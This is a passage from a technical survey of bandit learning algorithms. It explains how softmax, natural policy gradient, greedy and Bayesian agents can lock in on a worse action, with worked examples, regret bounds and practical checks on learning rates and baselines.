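have a finite sum over all n. They also proved that there is essentially only one way to fail. In every run where π goes to zero, B's probabilities have a finite sum, the agent takes B for the last time in some round, and after that only A's payoffs change π. Convergence to the wrong end is therefore lock-in in the strict sense, and not just a strong preference for A.

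The safe step size makes learning slow. With the step size 1/(n + 1), the worse action's probability shrinks only like (1/n)^Δ. When Δ is 0.2, cutting that probability to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many rounds. A larger C speeds up learning, but above some threshold the rule becomes unsafe, and the agent cannot find that threshold without knowing μ_A. Lamberton and Pagès had in mind an investor who divides a fund between two traders. They note that the success rates in such applications are usually close together, and the safe step is slowest in that case.

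### Penalising failure

The reward-inaction rule leaves the probabilities unchanged after a failure. In *A penalized bandit algorithm*, Lamberton and Pagès add a penalty that multiplies the chosen action's probability by 1 − ργ when it fails and gives the lost probability to the other action. π = 0 is no longer absorbing, because the first time the agent takes A there and fails, B's probability rises to ργ.

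If ρ stays constant while the steps γ_n shrink to zero at a suitable rate, π settles strictly between zero and one, and the better action always gets a probability above one half. In the running example, B ends up with a probability of 2/3 when ρ = 1 and about 0.91 when ρ = 0.1. The agent avoids lock-in, but it keeps taking the worse action, A, in about 33% or 9% of rounds, respectively, forever.

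A penalty that fades avoids this permanent loss. Lamberton and Pagès prove that π always converges to 1 if ρ_n goes to zero, the ratio γ_n/ρ_n stays bounded, and the products γ_nρ_n have an infinite sum. The proof assumes that neither action succeeds every time. When γ_n and ρ_n both shrink like 1/√n, so does the worse action's probability, whatever the success rates are. The sum of 1/√n is infinite, so the worse action also passes the test.

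*Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* (Gadat, Panloup and Saadane, 2015) shows that if a rule can converge to the wrong action, its expected regret grows in proportion to time, at a rate of at least Δ times the probability that it does so. The penalised rule keeps expected regret below a constant times √n, but the constant grows without limit as the worse action's success rate approaches 1. When both actions almost always succeed, there are few failures to trigger the penalty.

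Their remedy is to "over-penalise", or apply the small penalty after some or all successes as well. With well-chosen steps, this keeps expected regret after n rounds below 31.1 · √(2n) for every pair of success rates. In their simulations, the worst case was only about 0.9 · √n. No rule can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than √n across all such problems.

### Payoffs that depend on one another

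All of these results assume that each payoff is an independent draw with a fixed success rate. But a trader's results on one day may well be related to the previous day's. In *On ergodic two-armed bandits*, Tarrès and Vandekerkhove (2012) drop this assumption and treat each action's payoffs as a fixed but unknown list of zeros and ones, so the only randomness comes from the agent's own choices.

Tarrès and Vandekerkhove prove that the reward-inaction rule still finds the better action with the same safe step sizes as before, as long as the steps never increase. Each action's average payoff must settle towards its long-run value, but it can do so very slowly, with an error that shrinks only slightly faster than 1/log n. They note that many processes in which each payoff depends on the previous ones meet this condition. They also show that the rule can still converge to the wrong action in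 this setting when the steps are unsuitable.

The lists must not depend on what the agent does. If B gave lower rewards because the agent had neglected it, the theorem would not apply.

### Running the test

The test applies to a learning rule, not to a record of what an agent has done. Any finite record gives a finite sum, so it cannot show whether the probabilities would eventually add up to infinity. To check a rule:

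1. For each action, write down its probability in round t given everything that happened before that round. An average over many runs will not do, as the coin-tossing agent shows.
2. Suppose that the agent takes only the other actions from some round on, and work out how the probability changes. If the rule guarantees a minimum probability in each round, use the minimum.
3. Add up the probabilities over all later rounds. If the total can be finite, the agent may never take the action again. If it is infinite from every starting round and for every pattern of payoffs from the other actions, the agent will take the action infinitely often.
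4. If the total can be finite, check whether the neglected action could be the best one. If so, the expected regret grows in proportion to time.
5. If the total is infinite, add up the probabilities again over the number of rounds the agent will actually have. This gives the expected number of tries.

The last step matters because a rule can pass the test and still be too slow to be useful. With the schedule 1/t, the agent takes B about 6.5 times on average in the first 1,000 rounds, and it needs about 110 billion rounds to average 25 tries. A softmax learner that provably finds the best action can also be slow. In an experiment in *Small steps no more* with very large learning rates, some runs were still stuck on a worse action after a million rounds.

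## Checking whether a policy-gradient learner will settle on the wrong action

Two policy-gradient rules that look closely related get opposite results on the summation test. One is the softmax rule from the earlier section on why learning stops. The other is the *natural policy gradient*, which compensates for the way the softmax formula flattens the slope when a probability is close to zero or one. Researchers often interpret TRPO and PPO, two popular reinforcement-learning algorithms, as versions of the natural rule.

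Both rules use softmax policies. They differ in how a reward R changes the scores:

| | Softmax policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the action taken, which had probability p | rises by η(1 − p)R | rises by ηR/p |
| Score of another action with probability q | falls by ηqR | stays the same |
| Step when p is close to 1 | close to 0 | about ηR |

Importance weighting introduces a division by p, which cancels in the softmax rule but remains in the natural rule. So each round, the natural rule raises every action's score, on average, by η times that action's average reward, however rarely the agent takes it.

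If the agent knew all the rewards and could apply these average changes exactly, the natural rule would be far better. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.5, both start with probability 0.5, and η = 1. The natural rule raises the better action's probability to 0.993 in ten rounds, while the softmax rule takes about 160. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that with exact gradients the natural rule's shortfall in reward shrinks exponentially, while the softmax rule's shrinks only like 1/t. It also shows that the ranking reverses when the agent has to learn from the actions it takes.

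### The committal rate

To explain the reversal, Mei and colleagues suppose that the agent takes the same action a in every round, and they measure how fast the probability of everything else, 1 − π_t(a), goes to zero. The *committal rate* is the largest power α for which this remaining probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. In symbols,

κ(a) = sup{α ≥ 0 : t^α · (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded as t grows}.

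The rate is 0 if the remaining probability never falls below some positive number, 1 if it shrinks like 1/t, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

If a worse action has a committal rate above 1, the probabilities left for the other actions have a finite sum over all rounds. By the summation test, the agent then has a positive probability of taking the worse action in every round. Mei and colleagues therefore prove that a rule is guaranteed to find the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse action.

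The natural rule has an infinite rate on every action. Each time the agent takes an action, that action's score rises by at least ηR and the other scores don't change, so q, the total probability of the other actions, shrinks exponentially. Under the softmax rule, the steps get smaller as q shrinks. With two actions, the difference between the scores grows by 2ηRq per round and q is roughly exp(−difference), so q shrinks like 1/(2ηRt) and the rate is 1.

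A rate of exactly 1 is a borderline case. If the remaining probability shrank like 1/(t(log t)²), the rate would be 1, but the sum of that probability over time would be finite, so the agent could lock in. The softmax rule is safe because its remaining probability shrinks no faster than a constant times 1/t. A low rate doesn't guarantee success, since a rule that never changes its scores has a rate of 0 and learns nothing.

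These results assume that every reward is positive and that each action always gives the same reward. The agent could therefore learn an action's exact value by trying it once, so unlucky rewards do not cause the failure.

### Multiplying out the chance of failure

Take the same two actions, paying 1 and 0.5, with η = 1 and equal starting scores, but let the agent learn by the natural rule from what it actually does. In the first round it takes the worse action with probability 0.5. That action's score then rises by 0.5/0.5 = 1, which lifts its probability to 0.731. If the agent takes it again, the score rises by another 0.5/0.731 = 0.68 and the probability reaches 0.843. The chance that the agent takes the worse action in every round, forever, is

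0.5 × 0.731 × 0.843 × 0.907 × 0.944 × 0.966 × … ≈ 0.242.

The factors approach 1 so quickly that the first ten already bring the product down to 0.244.

The table compares the two rules in runs where the agent has taken only the worse action so far. With the softmax rule, that action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.622 and then 0.706, and each further increase is smaller than the last.

| Rounds | Chance of only the worse action, natural | Chance of only the worse action, softmax | Better action's next probability, natural | Better action's next probability, softmax |
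|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.244 | 0.066 | 0.003 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.242 | 0.006 | about 10⁻²² | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.242 | 0.0006 | about 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0.001 |

The softmax learner's chance of having missed the better action falls roughly like 0.6/t and goes to zero.

The figure of 0.242 understates the natural rule's failures, because an agent that starts well can still go wrong. If it takes the better action first, the worse action's probability drops to 0.12. If it then takes the worse action once, dividing by 0.12 raises that action's score by 4.2 and its probability to 0.90. Including all such runs, the agent settles permanently on the worse action in about 33% of cases. Its expected regret is about 165 over 1,000 rounds and keeps growing at the same rate.

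### Speed or certainty

The natural rule converges very fast when it succeeds, but this speed is hard to separate from its failures. A learner that closes in on the best action quickly must have a high committal rate on that action. If its rate is equally high on some worse action, it can lock in on that action instead. Mei and colleagues prove that a rule with the same committal rate on the best action and at least one other cannot both find the best action with probability 1 and have some chance of converging faster than 1/t. The theorem assumes that taking the best action in every round leaves its probability at least as high as any other sequence of actions would. The normalised policy gradient, which divides each step by the length of the gradient, also has an infinite committal rate and can also fail.

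One way to avoid the trade-off is to run several independent copies and keep the best. If each copy fails 33% of the time, five copies will all fail about once in 250 attempts. This works in a simulator, where a failed run wastes only computing time. It is less attractive in a clinic or a shop, where every copy's mistakes affect real patients or customers.

Mei and colleagues use the same theory to explain why TRPO and PPO often give very different results with different *random seeds*, the numbers that start a program's random number generator. That explanation is plausible, but their theorems cover the plain natural rule and don't show how practical additions, such as PPO's limits on the size of each update, affect the outcome.

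### What the baseline changes

Policy-gradient programs usually subtract a number b, the *baseline*, from each reward before they update the scores. If b doesn't depend on the action taken, subtracting it doesn't change the average update, so most researchers have treated the baseline as a way to reduce noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the baseline can also determine whether the agent finds the best action.

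With a baseline b, the natural rule adds η(R − b)/p to the score of the action taken. If b is below R, taking an action makes it more likely, even if it is a bad action. If b is above R, taking it makes it less likely. In the worked example, a baseline of 0.75 solves the problem because every step either raises the better action's score or lowers the worse one's. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what rewards the best and second-best actions give. A baseline above 1 would fail, because every action would become less likely whenever the agent took it, and the policy would never settle.

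A low baseline can cause lock-in. Chung and colleagues ran the natural rule for 200 steps on two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. The number of runs, out of 100, that ended on the worse action rose from 5 to 14 to 22 as the step size increased. Without a baseline, this particular trap would not exist, because a reward of 0 changes no scores. A baseline of −1 has the same effect as adding 1 to every reward, so a seemingly harmless change to the rewards can create a trap.

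The amount of noise does not explain these differences. For the same two actions, one baseline removes the noise completely. Chung and colleagues moved that baseline up or down by the same amount, which adds the same variance either way. Moving it down by more than 1 gives the agent a positive chance of settling on the worse action. They found no such chance when they moved it up.

Choosing the baseline with the least variance can be a mistake. With three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, that baseline can lie below 0.7, so taking the second-best action makes the agent more likely to take it again. Chung and colleagues prove that the agent can then settle on a worse action, while a noisier baseline leads it to the best action with probability 1. In their plots of 15 runs, the policy started with only a 0.6% chance of taking the best action. Some runs with the least-variance baseline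 went to the second-best action, while all the runs that used the policy's current average reward as the baseline reached the best one, though sometimes slowly.

### Softmax always gets there eventually

For the softmax rule, *Small steps no more* proves that the learner settles on the best action even when rewards are noisy. With any constant learning rate, however large, the probability of the best action converges to 1 in almost every run, provided that no two actions have the same average reward.

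The first half of the proof shows that the agent never ends up taking just one action. Suppose it did. Then the other actions' probabilities, summed over time, would be finite. Each softmax step is at most proportional to the other actions' total probability at that time, so the steps would also have a finite sum, and every score would stay within fixed limits. But then every action's probability would stay above some positive number, making the sum of probabilities infinite. This contradiction shows that the agent takes at least two actions infinitely often. The second half shows that the best action must be one of them and that its probability must approach 1.

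Earlier theory covered only very small learning rates. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved convergence for rates below a limit that shrinks with the square of the gap. In the four-action test problem of *Small steps no more*, that limit is about 0.00007, while the experiments used rates from 1 to 1,000. At rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly found the best action. After a million rounds, one of the ten runs at a rate of 100 and three of the ten at 1,000 were still far from it.

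To tell how much such delays cost, one has to look at regret.

### The learning rate and the gap

Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, find a sharp change in regret when the learning rate is close to the gap Δ. They consider the softmax rule with two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and equal starting scores. Below the threshold, regret over T rounds is at most

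log(1 + 4ηΔT)/(2η) + Δ/(2η(Δ − ηC)),

where C is a number slightly above 1 for small η, and the bound requires ηC < Δ. With Δ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and T = 20,000, this comes to about 81. Choosing at random would cost 1,000.

Above the threshold, regret grows like a power of T on some problems. In an example from Baudry and colleagues, the better action gives a reward of 1 with probability (1 + Δ)/2 and −1 otherwise, and the other action always gives 0. A reward of 0 changes no scores, so the agent learns only when it takes the better action. A run of −1 rewards can then lower that action's probability so far that the agent stops taking it.

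A rough calculation gives the size of the effect:

1. When the better action's probability is small, each win or loss moves the difference between the scores by about 2η.
2. To push the probability down to about 1/T, the agent needs about m = log T/(2η) more losses than wins. After that, it will probably not take the better action again within T rounds.
3. The chance that losses ever lead wins by m is ((1 − Δ)/(1 + Δ))^m, by the standard formula for a gambler's ruin.
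4. Substituting m gives a chance of T^(−λ/η), where λ = ½ log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)) is just above Δ.
5. Such a run loses about ΔT, so expected regret grows at least roughly like T^(1 − λ/η).

Baudry and colleagues prove a lower bound with this exponent, apart from logarithmic factors and an arbitrarily small reduction. When Δ = 0.1, λ is 0.1003. The exponent for η = 0.5 is then 1 − 0.1003/0.5 ≈ 0.80, so a run ten times as long has about 6.3 times the regret. For η = 0.2, the exponent is about 0.5.

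They also ran 10,000 simulations at each of four learning rates, with Δ = 0.1 and a second action that paid 1 or −1 with equal probability. The table gives the percentage of runs that did worse than an agent choosing at random would do on average.

| Learning rate | After 5,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
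| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

The rough calculation assumes that the second action has no noise, and it predicts that about 14% of runs will fail at η = 0.5 and T = 20,000. It also predicts that making the runs four times as long should multiply the share of failed runs by 4^(−0.2) = 0.76 at η = 0.5 and by 0.5 at η = 0.2. The observed factors are 0.78 and 0.47. The convergence theorem guarantees that the failed runs eventually recover, but at the highest learning rate, most of those stuck after 5,000 rounds must still have been stuck after 20,000.

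When an agent knows the number of rounds T but not the gap, Baudry and colleagues suggest η = √(log T/T), which is about 0.022 for 20,000 rounds. With two actions, this keeps regret below a constant times √(T log T), whatever the gap.

### More than two actions

A learning rate that is safe for two actions may be too high for K actions. The best action's score changes in the same way whether it competes with one action or with many identical ones, so the softmax rule does not slow down when there are more actions. Baudry and colleagues prove that the rate must shrink at least in proportion to 1/K to guarantee logarithmic regret, and conjecture that the threshold is near 2Δ/K. In a test with ten actions and Δ = 0.1, where that threshold would be 0.02, about 30% of runs failed at a rate of 0.5.

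Research in 2026 found a harder case. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, replaces the separate rounds with a continuous random process, which makes the mathematics easier. The hard problem has a best action, a second action that is worse by a small Δ, and many others that are worse by 1. At first, the agent mostly takes bad actions, so both good ones are far above average and their scores rise together. The difference between their scores changes at an average rate of

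η[π₂Δ + (π₁ − π₂)r],

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the best and second-best actions and r is the policy's current expected loss per round. The first term favours the best action, but the second favours whichever of the two is ahead. Early on r is close to 1. If Δ is 0.002, the second term wins as soon as π₁ is more than about 0.2% below π₂, and noise can easily cause a lead of that size. By the time the bad actions have faded, one of the two good ones has nearly all the probability, and it may be the wrong one.

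To prevent this, the learning rate has to be of order Δ², which is 0.01 for a gap of 0.1. With only two actions, it could be almost 0.1. Lattimore proves that when the rate is above order Δ², regret on this problem grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the number of actions is only logarithmic in the number of rounds. Simulations with separate rounds behaved the same way, but the effect seemed to disappear with only three actions.

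On the positive side, Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves a guarantee for ordinary separate rounds. If η is at most

Δ_min²/(120 · Δ_max · log(nK)),

where n is the number of rounds and Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps, then regret is at most a constant times K log K log n/η. Several actions may tie for best. The guarantee is safe but too cautious to be of much practical use. With ten actions, gaps from 0.1 to 1 and 20,000 rounds, the permitted rate is about 0.000007, and the bound on regret is then far larger than the most the agent could lose.

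Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, show that regret still grows logarithmically at a much higher learning rate, of order Δ/K, as Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. Their bound also contains a fixed term that is exponential in the number of actions. For ten actions that all trail the best by 0.1, this term is above ten million, so the bound is not useful until the run is longer than about 100 million rounds. The result is consistent with Lattimore's hard problem because a term exponential in the number of actions grows like a power of n if the number of actions grows like log n. At a rate of order Δ/K, regret can grow in proportion to time for a very long period before its growth becomes logarithmic.

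### When actions share parameters

All these guarantees for the softmax rule assume that each action has its own independent score. A neural network calculates all the scores from shared parameters, so changing one action's score also changes others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can cause permanent failure again, even when the agent knows every reward and follows the exact gradient.

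In one of their examples, three actions pay 12, 8 and 4, and two parameters x and y determine the scores:

- The action that pays 12 has the score 8x.
- The action that pays 8 has the score 2x + 5y.
- The action that pays 4 has the score 2x + y.

Suppose that x = −3 and y = −1.2, so the agent nearly always takes the action that pays 4. The nearest improvement is the second-best action, which pays 8, and the gradient raises y to make it more likely. But each unit of y also puts the best action's score 5 points further behind the second-best action's, while the worst action's score falls behind by only 4. As y grows, the worst action's probability shrinks like 1/t and the best action's like 1/t^1.25. The sum of 1/t^1.25 over time is finite, so the total pull towards the best action is too small to have any effect.

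The rewards in this example are a linear function of the features that determine the scores (1.5 times the number multiplying x, plus the number multiplying y), so the model can represent them exactly, and the failure must have another cause. Lin and colleagues give conditions on the features under which the softmax rule finds the best action at any constant learning rate. One condition is that some setting of the parameters ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards. The learner fails in this example even though the condition is met, so the condition is not enough on its own.

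### What to check

You can test a learner by running its update rule, including the baseline, with the same action and reward in every round, and plotting the logarithm of the probability left for the other actions against the logarithm of the round number. If the slope stays steeper than −1, the agent can lock in to that action for good, and a lower learning rate makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out. The softmax rule without a baseline gives a slope of about −1 when rewards are positive.

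For a softmax learner with rewards between −1 and 1, the learning rate should be below a threshold near Δ, the smallest gap that matters. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the updates as multiplying the learning rate by 10, so the threshold depends on the reward scale. If rewards run from −10 to 10 and the gap on that scale is 1, dividing the rewards by 10 gives a gap of 0.1, and the rate for the original rewards should be below about 0.1/10, or 0.01.

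With more than two actions, 2Δ/K is a reasonable first guess for the rate, but it is only a conjecture, and it is too high when two good actions are nearly tied and many others are much worse. The rate may then have to be closer to Δ². If the actions share parameters, none of these thresholds is a guarantee, so it makes sense to start some runs from policies that strongly favour a worse action and see whether they recover.

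Finally, running many random seeds and looking at each result separately can reveal failures that an average hides. In the simulations by Baudry and colleagues, regret formed two clusters, one for runs that found the best action and one for runs that had not, and the average fell between them, where there were few runs. A small number of seeds can miss the second cluster. If 15.5% of runs fail, the chance that every run succeeds is about 19% with ten seeds and 3% with twenty. It also helps to record when each run becomes nearly certain of one action, since a run that does so early has had little chance to compare the others. The section on language models covers the same warning sign, which appears there as falling policy entropy.

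## Agents that always take what looks best

A *greedy* agent always takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. It uses no randomness and never tries an action just to learn about it. Earlier sections showed such an agent getting stuck when each action's rewards carry no information about the others, but in most real problems the rewards are related. A shop owner knows that fewer people buy at a higher price, and a news editor knows that similar headlines attract similar numbers of clicks. An agent that can use the rewards from one action to learn about others might not need to explore at all.

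### A false account that fits the evidence

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* works out exactly which problems are safe for a greedy agent that has a finite list of possible *reward functions*. A reward function gives every action an average reward. One function on the list is true, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent first tries each action at least once. In every later round, it uses least squares to find the function that best fits all the rewards so far, then takes the action with the highest average reward under that function.

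A *decoy* is a false reward function on the list that gives the highest average reward to an action that isn't actually the best, but is correct about that action's average. In the earlier example, where A averages 0.6 and B averages either 0.4 or 0.8, the reward function that gives B an average of 0.4 is a decoy if the true average is 0.8.

By the theorem, if the list contains no decoy for the true function, the greedy agent's regret grows at most logarithmically, whatever happens in the first tries. If there is a decoy and the agent starts by trying each action once, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy's best action in every round after that.

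To see why the agent stays there, let Γ be the smallest non-zero difference, on any action, between the decoy and any other function on the list. Suppose two things happen:

- The first try of every other action gives a reward within Γ/2 of the decoy's figure for that action.
- The average reward of the decoy's best action stays within Γ/2 of its true value in every round.

Every observed average is then within Γ/2 of the decoy's value for that action. A rival function that disagrees with the decoy about some action disagrees by at least Γ, so it is further from that action's average. The decoy therefore fits best, and the agent takes the action the decoy rates highest. This gives no new evidence about the other actions, so the same reasoning applies in every later round.

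Both conditions have positive probability. The first requires only a fixed number of lucky or unlucky draws. The second requires luck only in the early rounds, because an average over many rewards hardly changes. The two conditions are independent because they concern the rewards of different actions, so the probability that both hold is the product of their probabilities, which is also positive.

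The proof assumes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the example with A and B, Γ is 0.4, and B's first reward falls between 0.2 and 0.6 with a probability of about 15%. The true chance of failure is higher, at 42%, because both functions agree about A, so only B's first reward matters, and any value below 0.6 traps the agent. The minimum chance of failure that the proof guarantees shrinks exponentially in K/Γ², where K is the number of actions. With many actions or a small Γ, it becomes tiny and may be far below the true chance.

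### How common decoys are

Decoys can occur even when the agent knows that the reward is a weighted sum of the settings it chooses. Suppose a site has two settings, x and y, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and the average reward is 0.5x + 0.3y. The best choice is to switch both on, which gives 0.8. Switching on only x gives 0.2. The false account 0.1x − 0.1y also gives 0.2 for x on and y off, but makes that the best combination. An agent can keep choosing it forever, because the average reward from one combination isn't enough to determine both weights.

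The paper finds decoys for almost every instance of this linear kind, and also when rewards are a polynomial in a single number or when the agent knows only that similar actions have similar rewards. In that last case, nearly any worse action can trap the agent, because the false account gives that action the highest reward and lets the rewards of all other actions fall away from it as steeply as the similarity rule allows.

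Some structures rule out decoys, for example when the agent knows the sum of two actions' average rewards. Greedy choice succeeds in such cases because the problem is easy. Any method that drops an action once the evidence shows it to be worse would also succeed, so the result doesn't favor greedy choice over those methods.

A more useful exception arises when the situation changes from round to round. Suppose a news site predicts clicks from several features of each headline and visitor, using unknown weights. If every headline's features vary enough between visitors, even a greedy site gets data on many combinations of features from the headlines it chooses. Each combination gives an equation for the weights, and with enough different equations the site can solve for all of them. A little random variation is enough. If the variation has standard deviation σ, regret over T rounds is at most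 about √T/σ, apart from logarithmic factors, so less variation allows more regret.

This protection fails if one headline's reward depends on a weight that affects no other headline, because a site that avoids that headline never learns the weight. Variety among visitors is also not enough if the site knows only that similar cases have similar results, because what it learns about one headline doesn't determine the value of a very different one.

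### More tries at the start

When trying one action gives no information about the others, an agent can lower the risk of settling on a worse action by trying each one more often before it turns greedy. With two actions tried N₀ times each, the most obvious way to settle on the worse one is for every try of the better one to fail. If the better action's success rate is 0.8 and N₀ is 10, the chance of that is about 1 in 10 million.

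An agent is much more likely to give up the better action for good when the actions are close in value. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the chance of never taking the better action again is at least a constant times 1/√N₀, as long as the gap Δ is small compared with 1/√N₀. Since N₀ is the number of initial tries, quadrupling the tries only halves this bound. For a wider gap, the bound falls exponentially with N₀Δ², so extra tries help most when the better action is already easy to identify.

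The setting is online reviews. Each customer reads all the earlier reviews, buys whichever of two products looks better, and leaves a review. No customer tries the worse-looking product just to inform later customers. Customers may value a product with n reviews anywhere within √(η/n) of its average, where η measures how far they stray, so they can be pessimistic, mildly optimistic or random within that range. As long as η is constant, the chance of failure stays above a fixed positive number, however many customers come.

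This kind of randomness does not guarantee that agents keep trying every option. If the better product's early reviews are bad enough, its whole range lies below the other product's range, and every customer then chooses the worse product with certainty. UCB1 avoids this problem because its margin grows with the number of rounds.

### When there are very many actions

Greedy choice can also work well when there are so many actions that many are nearly as good as the best. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues study this case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020). In their problems, the number of actions k is at least √T, where T is the number of rounds, and each action's average reward is drawn independently from a common distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

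Suppose there are 100 actions with rewards of 0 or 1. About ten of them have a true average above 0.9. The paper shows that each of these has at least a 20% chance of keeping its observed average above 0.8 forever. The chance that no such action exists among the 100 is therefore at most

(1 − 0.1 × 0.202)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

In the other 87% of cases, the greedy agent cannot settle on an action whose true average is below 0.8. That action's observed average would eventually fall below 0.8, and the agent would switch to the one whose observed average never does. With 300 actions, the 13% drops to about 0.2%.

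The agent still gets stuck on one action and will probably never return to the best one, but it loses less because the action it's stuck on is nearly as good.

With k actions and T rounds, regret for rewards of 0 or 1 is at most the larger of k and T/k, apart from logarithmic factors. The T/k term is the loss from settling on a slightly worse action, and the k term comes mainly from trying so many actions. The two are equal at k = √T, where regret is of order √T. No rule can do better than that order when there are at least √T actions. If there are more, the agent can pick √T of them at random and ignore the rest. With 10,000 rounds and 5,000 actions, it would try only 100. With normally distributed rewards, the agent should keep about T^(2/3) actions, and the guarantee weakens to order T^(2/3).

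These rates require the number of actions to grow with the number of rounds. If there are only 100 actions and the run never ends, the agent keeps losing a little each round, and regret again grows in proportion to time. The rates also require enough actions near the top of the reward distribution. In simulations by Bayati and colleagues with features from a letter-recognition dataset, greedy choice did well with 300 actions and much worse with eight.

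### When stopping is the best plan

The agent so far has been short-sighted, but an agent that plans ahead perfectly and accounts for the value of everything it could learn may also lock in on the wrong action.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a shop's choice of price as a bandit problem. The seller doesn't know how demand depends on price, learns from each customer's response, and wants the highest total profit, with later profits counting for less. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild concluded that when the set of prices is finite, a seller who follows the best possible plan won't necessarily ever find the best price.

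For example, a seller may choose between two prices, A and B. The seller knows that price A earns an average profit of 0.6 per customer. Price B earns a profit of 1 per sale, but the seller doesn't know whether 80% or 40% of customers would buy at that price, and thinks the two are equally likely. Profit earned one customer later is worth β times as much to the seller, where β is 0.99 for a patient seller.

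Let p be the seller's current probability that B is the better price. What could the seller gain or lose by trying B once more, compared with staying at A for good?

1. On this customer, B earns 0.2 more than A with probability p and 0.2 less with probability 1 − p.
2. On later customers, the seller gains at most 0.2 each if B is better. If B is worse, there is nothing to gain. Future gains are therefore worth at most 0.2pβ/(1 − β).
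3. The total is at most 0.2p/(1 − β) − 0.2(1 − p), which is negative whenever p/(1 − p) is below 1 − β.

With β = 0.99, the seller should give up on B for good by the time the odds in its favour fall below 1 to 100, and after that the odds never change.

When B is in fact better, the chance that the seller gives up on it is at most 1 in 100. The odds that B is better start at 1 to 1. Each sale doubles them and each refusal cuts them to a third, so five refusals in a row are enough to make the seller give up, as are some other unlucky sequences. When B is better, the expected odds against it after the next customer equal the present odds against it, since 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 3 = 1. These odds start at 1 and shrink towards 0 in the runs where the seller never gives up. In the other runs they pass 100, and they are at most 300 when they first do so, because a refusal only triples them. For the average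 to stay at 1, the chance of passing 100 must lie between 1/300 and 1/100.

At least 1 in 300 of these patient sellers therefore settles on the wrong price. Sellers who give up before the odds reach 1 to 100 make this mistake more often. For β = 0.9, at least 1 in 30 sellers makes it. More patient sellers make it less often, but some still do for any β below 1.

None of these sellers has made a planning mistake, because they stop when another try would cost more than they could expect it to earn. Regret still grows in proportion to time in the unlucky runs because it weights all customers equally, while the sellers give later customers less weight.

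### A price that gives no information

A seller can also stop learning while still unsure, and without ruling out any price. Harrison and colleagues consider a seller who can set any price p between 0.5 and 1.5 and who knows that the probability of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give 0.5, so the seller's beliefs stay the same whether or not a customer buys.

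The seller is greedy, meaning it always sets the price with the highest expected profit on the next customer. If the seller gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, that price is 1, and learning stops. The best price is 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so charging 1 loses about 8% of the achievable profit if the first formula is correct and 6% if the second is.

The seller can end up at this belief even after starting from a different one. As the belief approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1 and the seller learns less from each sale, so the belief can never jump past 2/3. From a starting belief of 1/2, the seller is certain to end at 2/3 if the second formula is true, and does so half the time if the first is true. In this trap, the seller stays undecided forever because sales at the compromise price cannot show which formula is true, whereas the decoys above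 involve becoming convinced of a false account.

Whether this trap exists depends on the shape of the demand curves. In another example from the same paper, the curves are S-shaped, and the greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes. This jump skips the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller learns the truth quickly. In simulations of the linear example, keeping the price at least 0.2 away from 1 limited the total loss to the profit from about seven customers.

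Planning ahead doesn't always help either. Harrison and colleagues credit McLennan with showing in 1984 that, for some pairs of linear demand curves, even the best plan has a positive probability of leading to the uninformative price. That result depends on the seller discounting the future.

### A prior that forbids exploration

An agent can also lock in without bad luck. The unlucky sellers tried price B, but some prior beliefs stop an agent from ever trying anything new.

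AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It gives a positive prior probability to every environment that a computer program could describe, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No real machine could carry out the calculation. Although AIXI's prior rules out no computable environment, the agent may never overcome a mistaken starting belief.

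Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for any computable policy, a *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow it. The prior puts most of its weight on a "hell" environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, every reward from then on is 0.

Let the policy be "always take A", where A pays 0.6 on average and B would pay 0.8. Give hell 100 times the weight of the agent's ordinary beliefs, which makes the probabilities about 99% and 1%. The argument then takes three steps:

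1. While the agent takes A, hell and the ordinary beliefs predict exactly the same rewards. No amount of experience changes the 99% and 1%.
2. Taking B would give nothing in hell. Under the ordinary beliefs it could give at most 1 per round, the highest possible reward. Its expected value is therefore at most about 0.01 per round.
3. Taking A gives about 0.6, so the agent takes A, and the same comparison comes out the same way in every later round.

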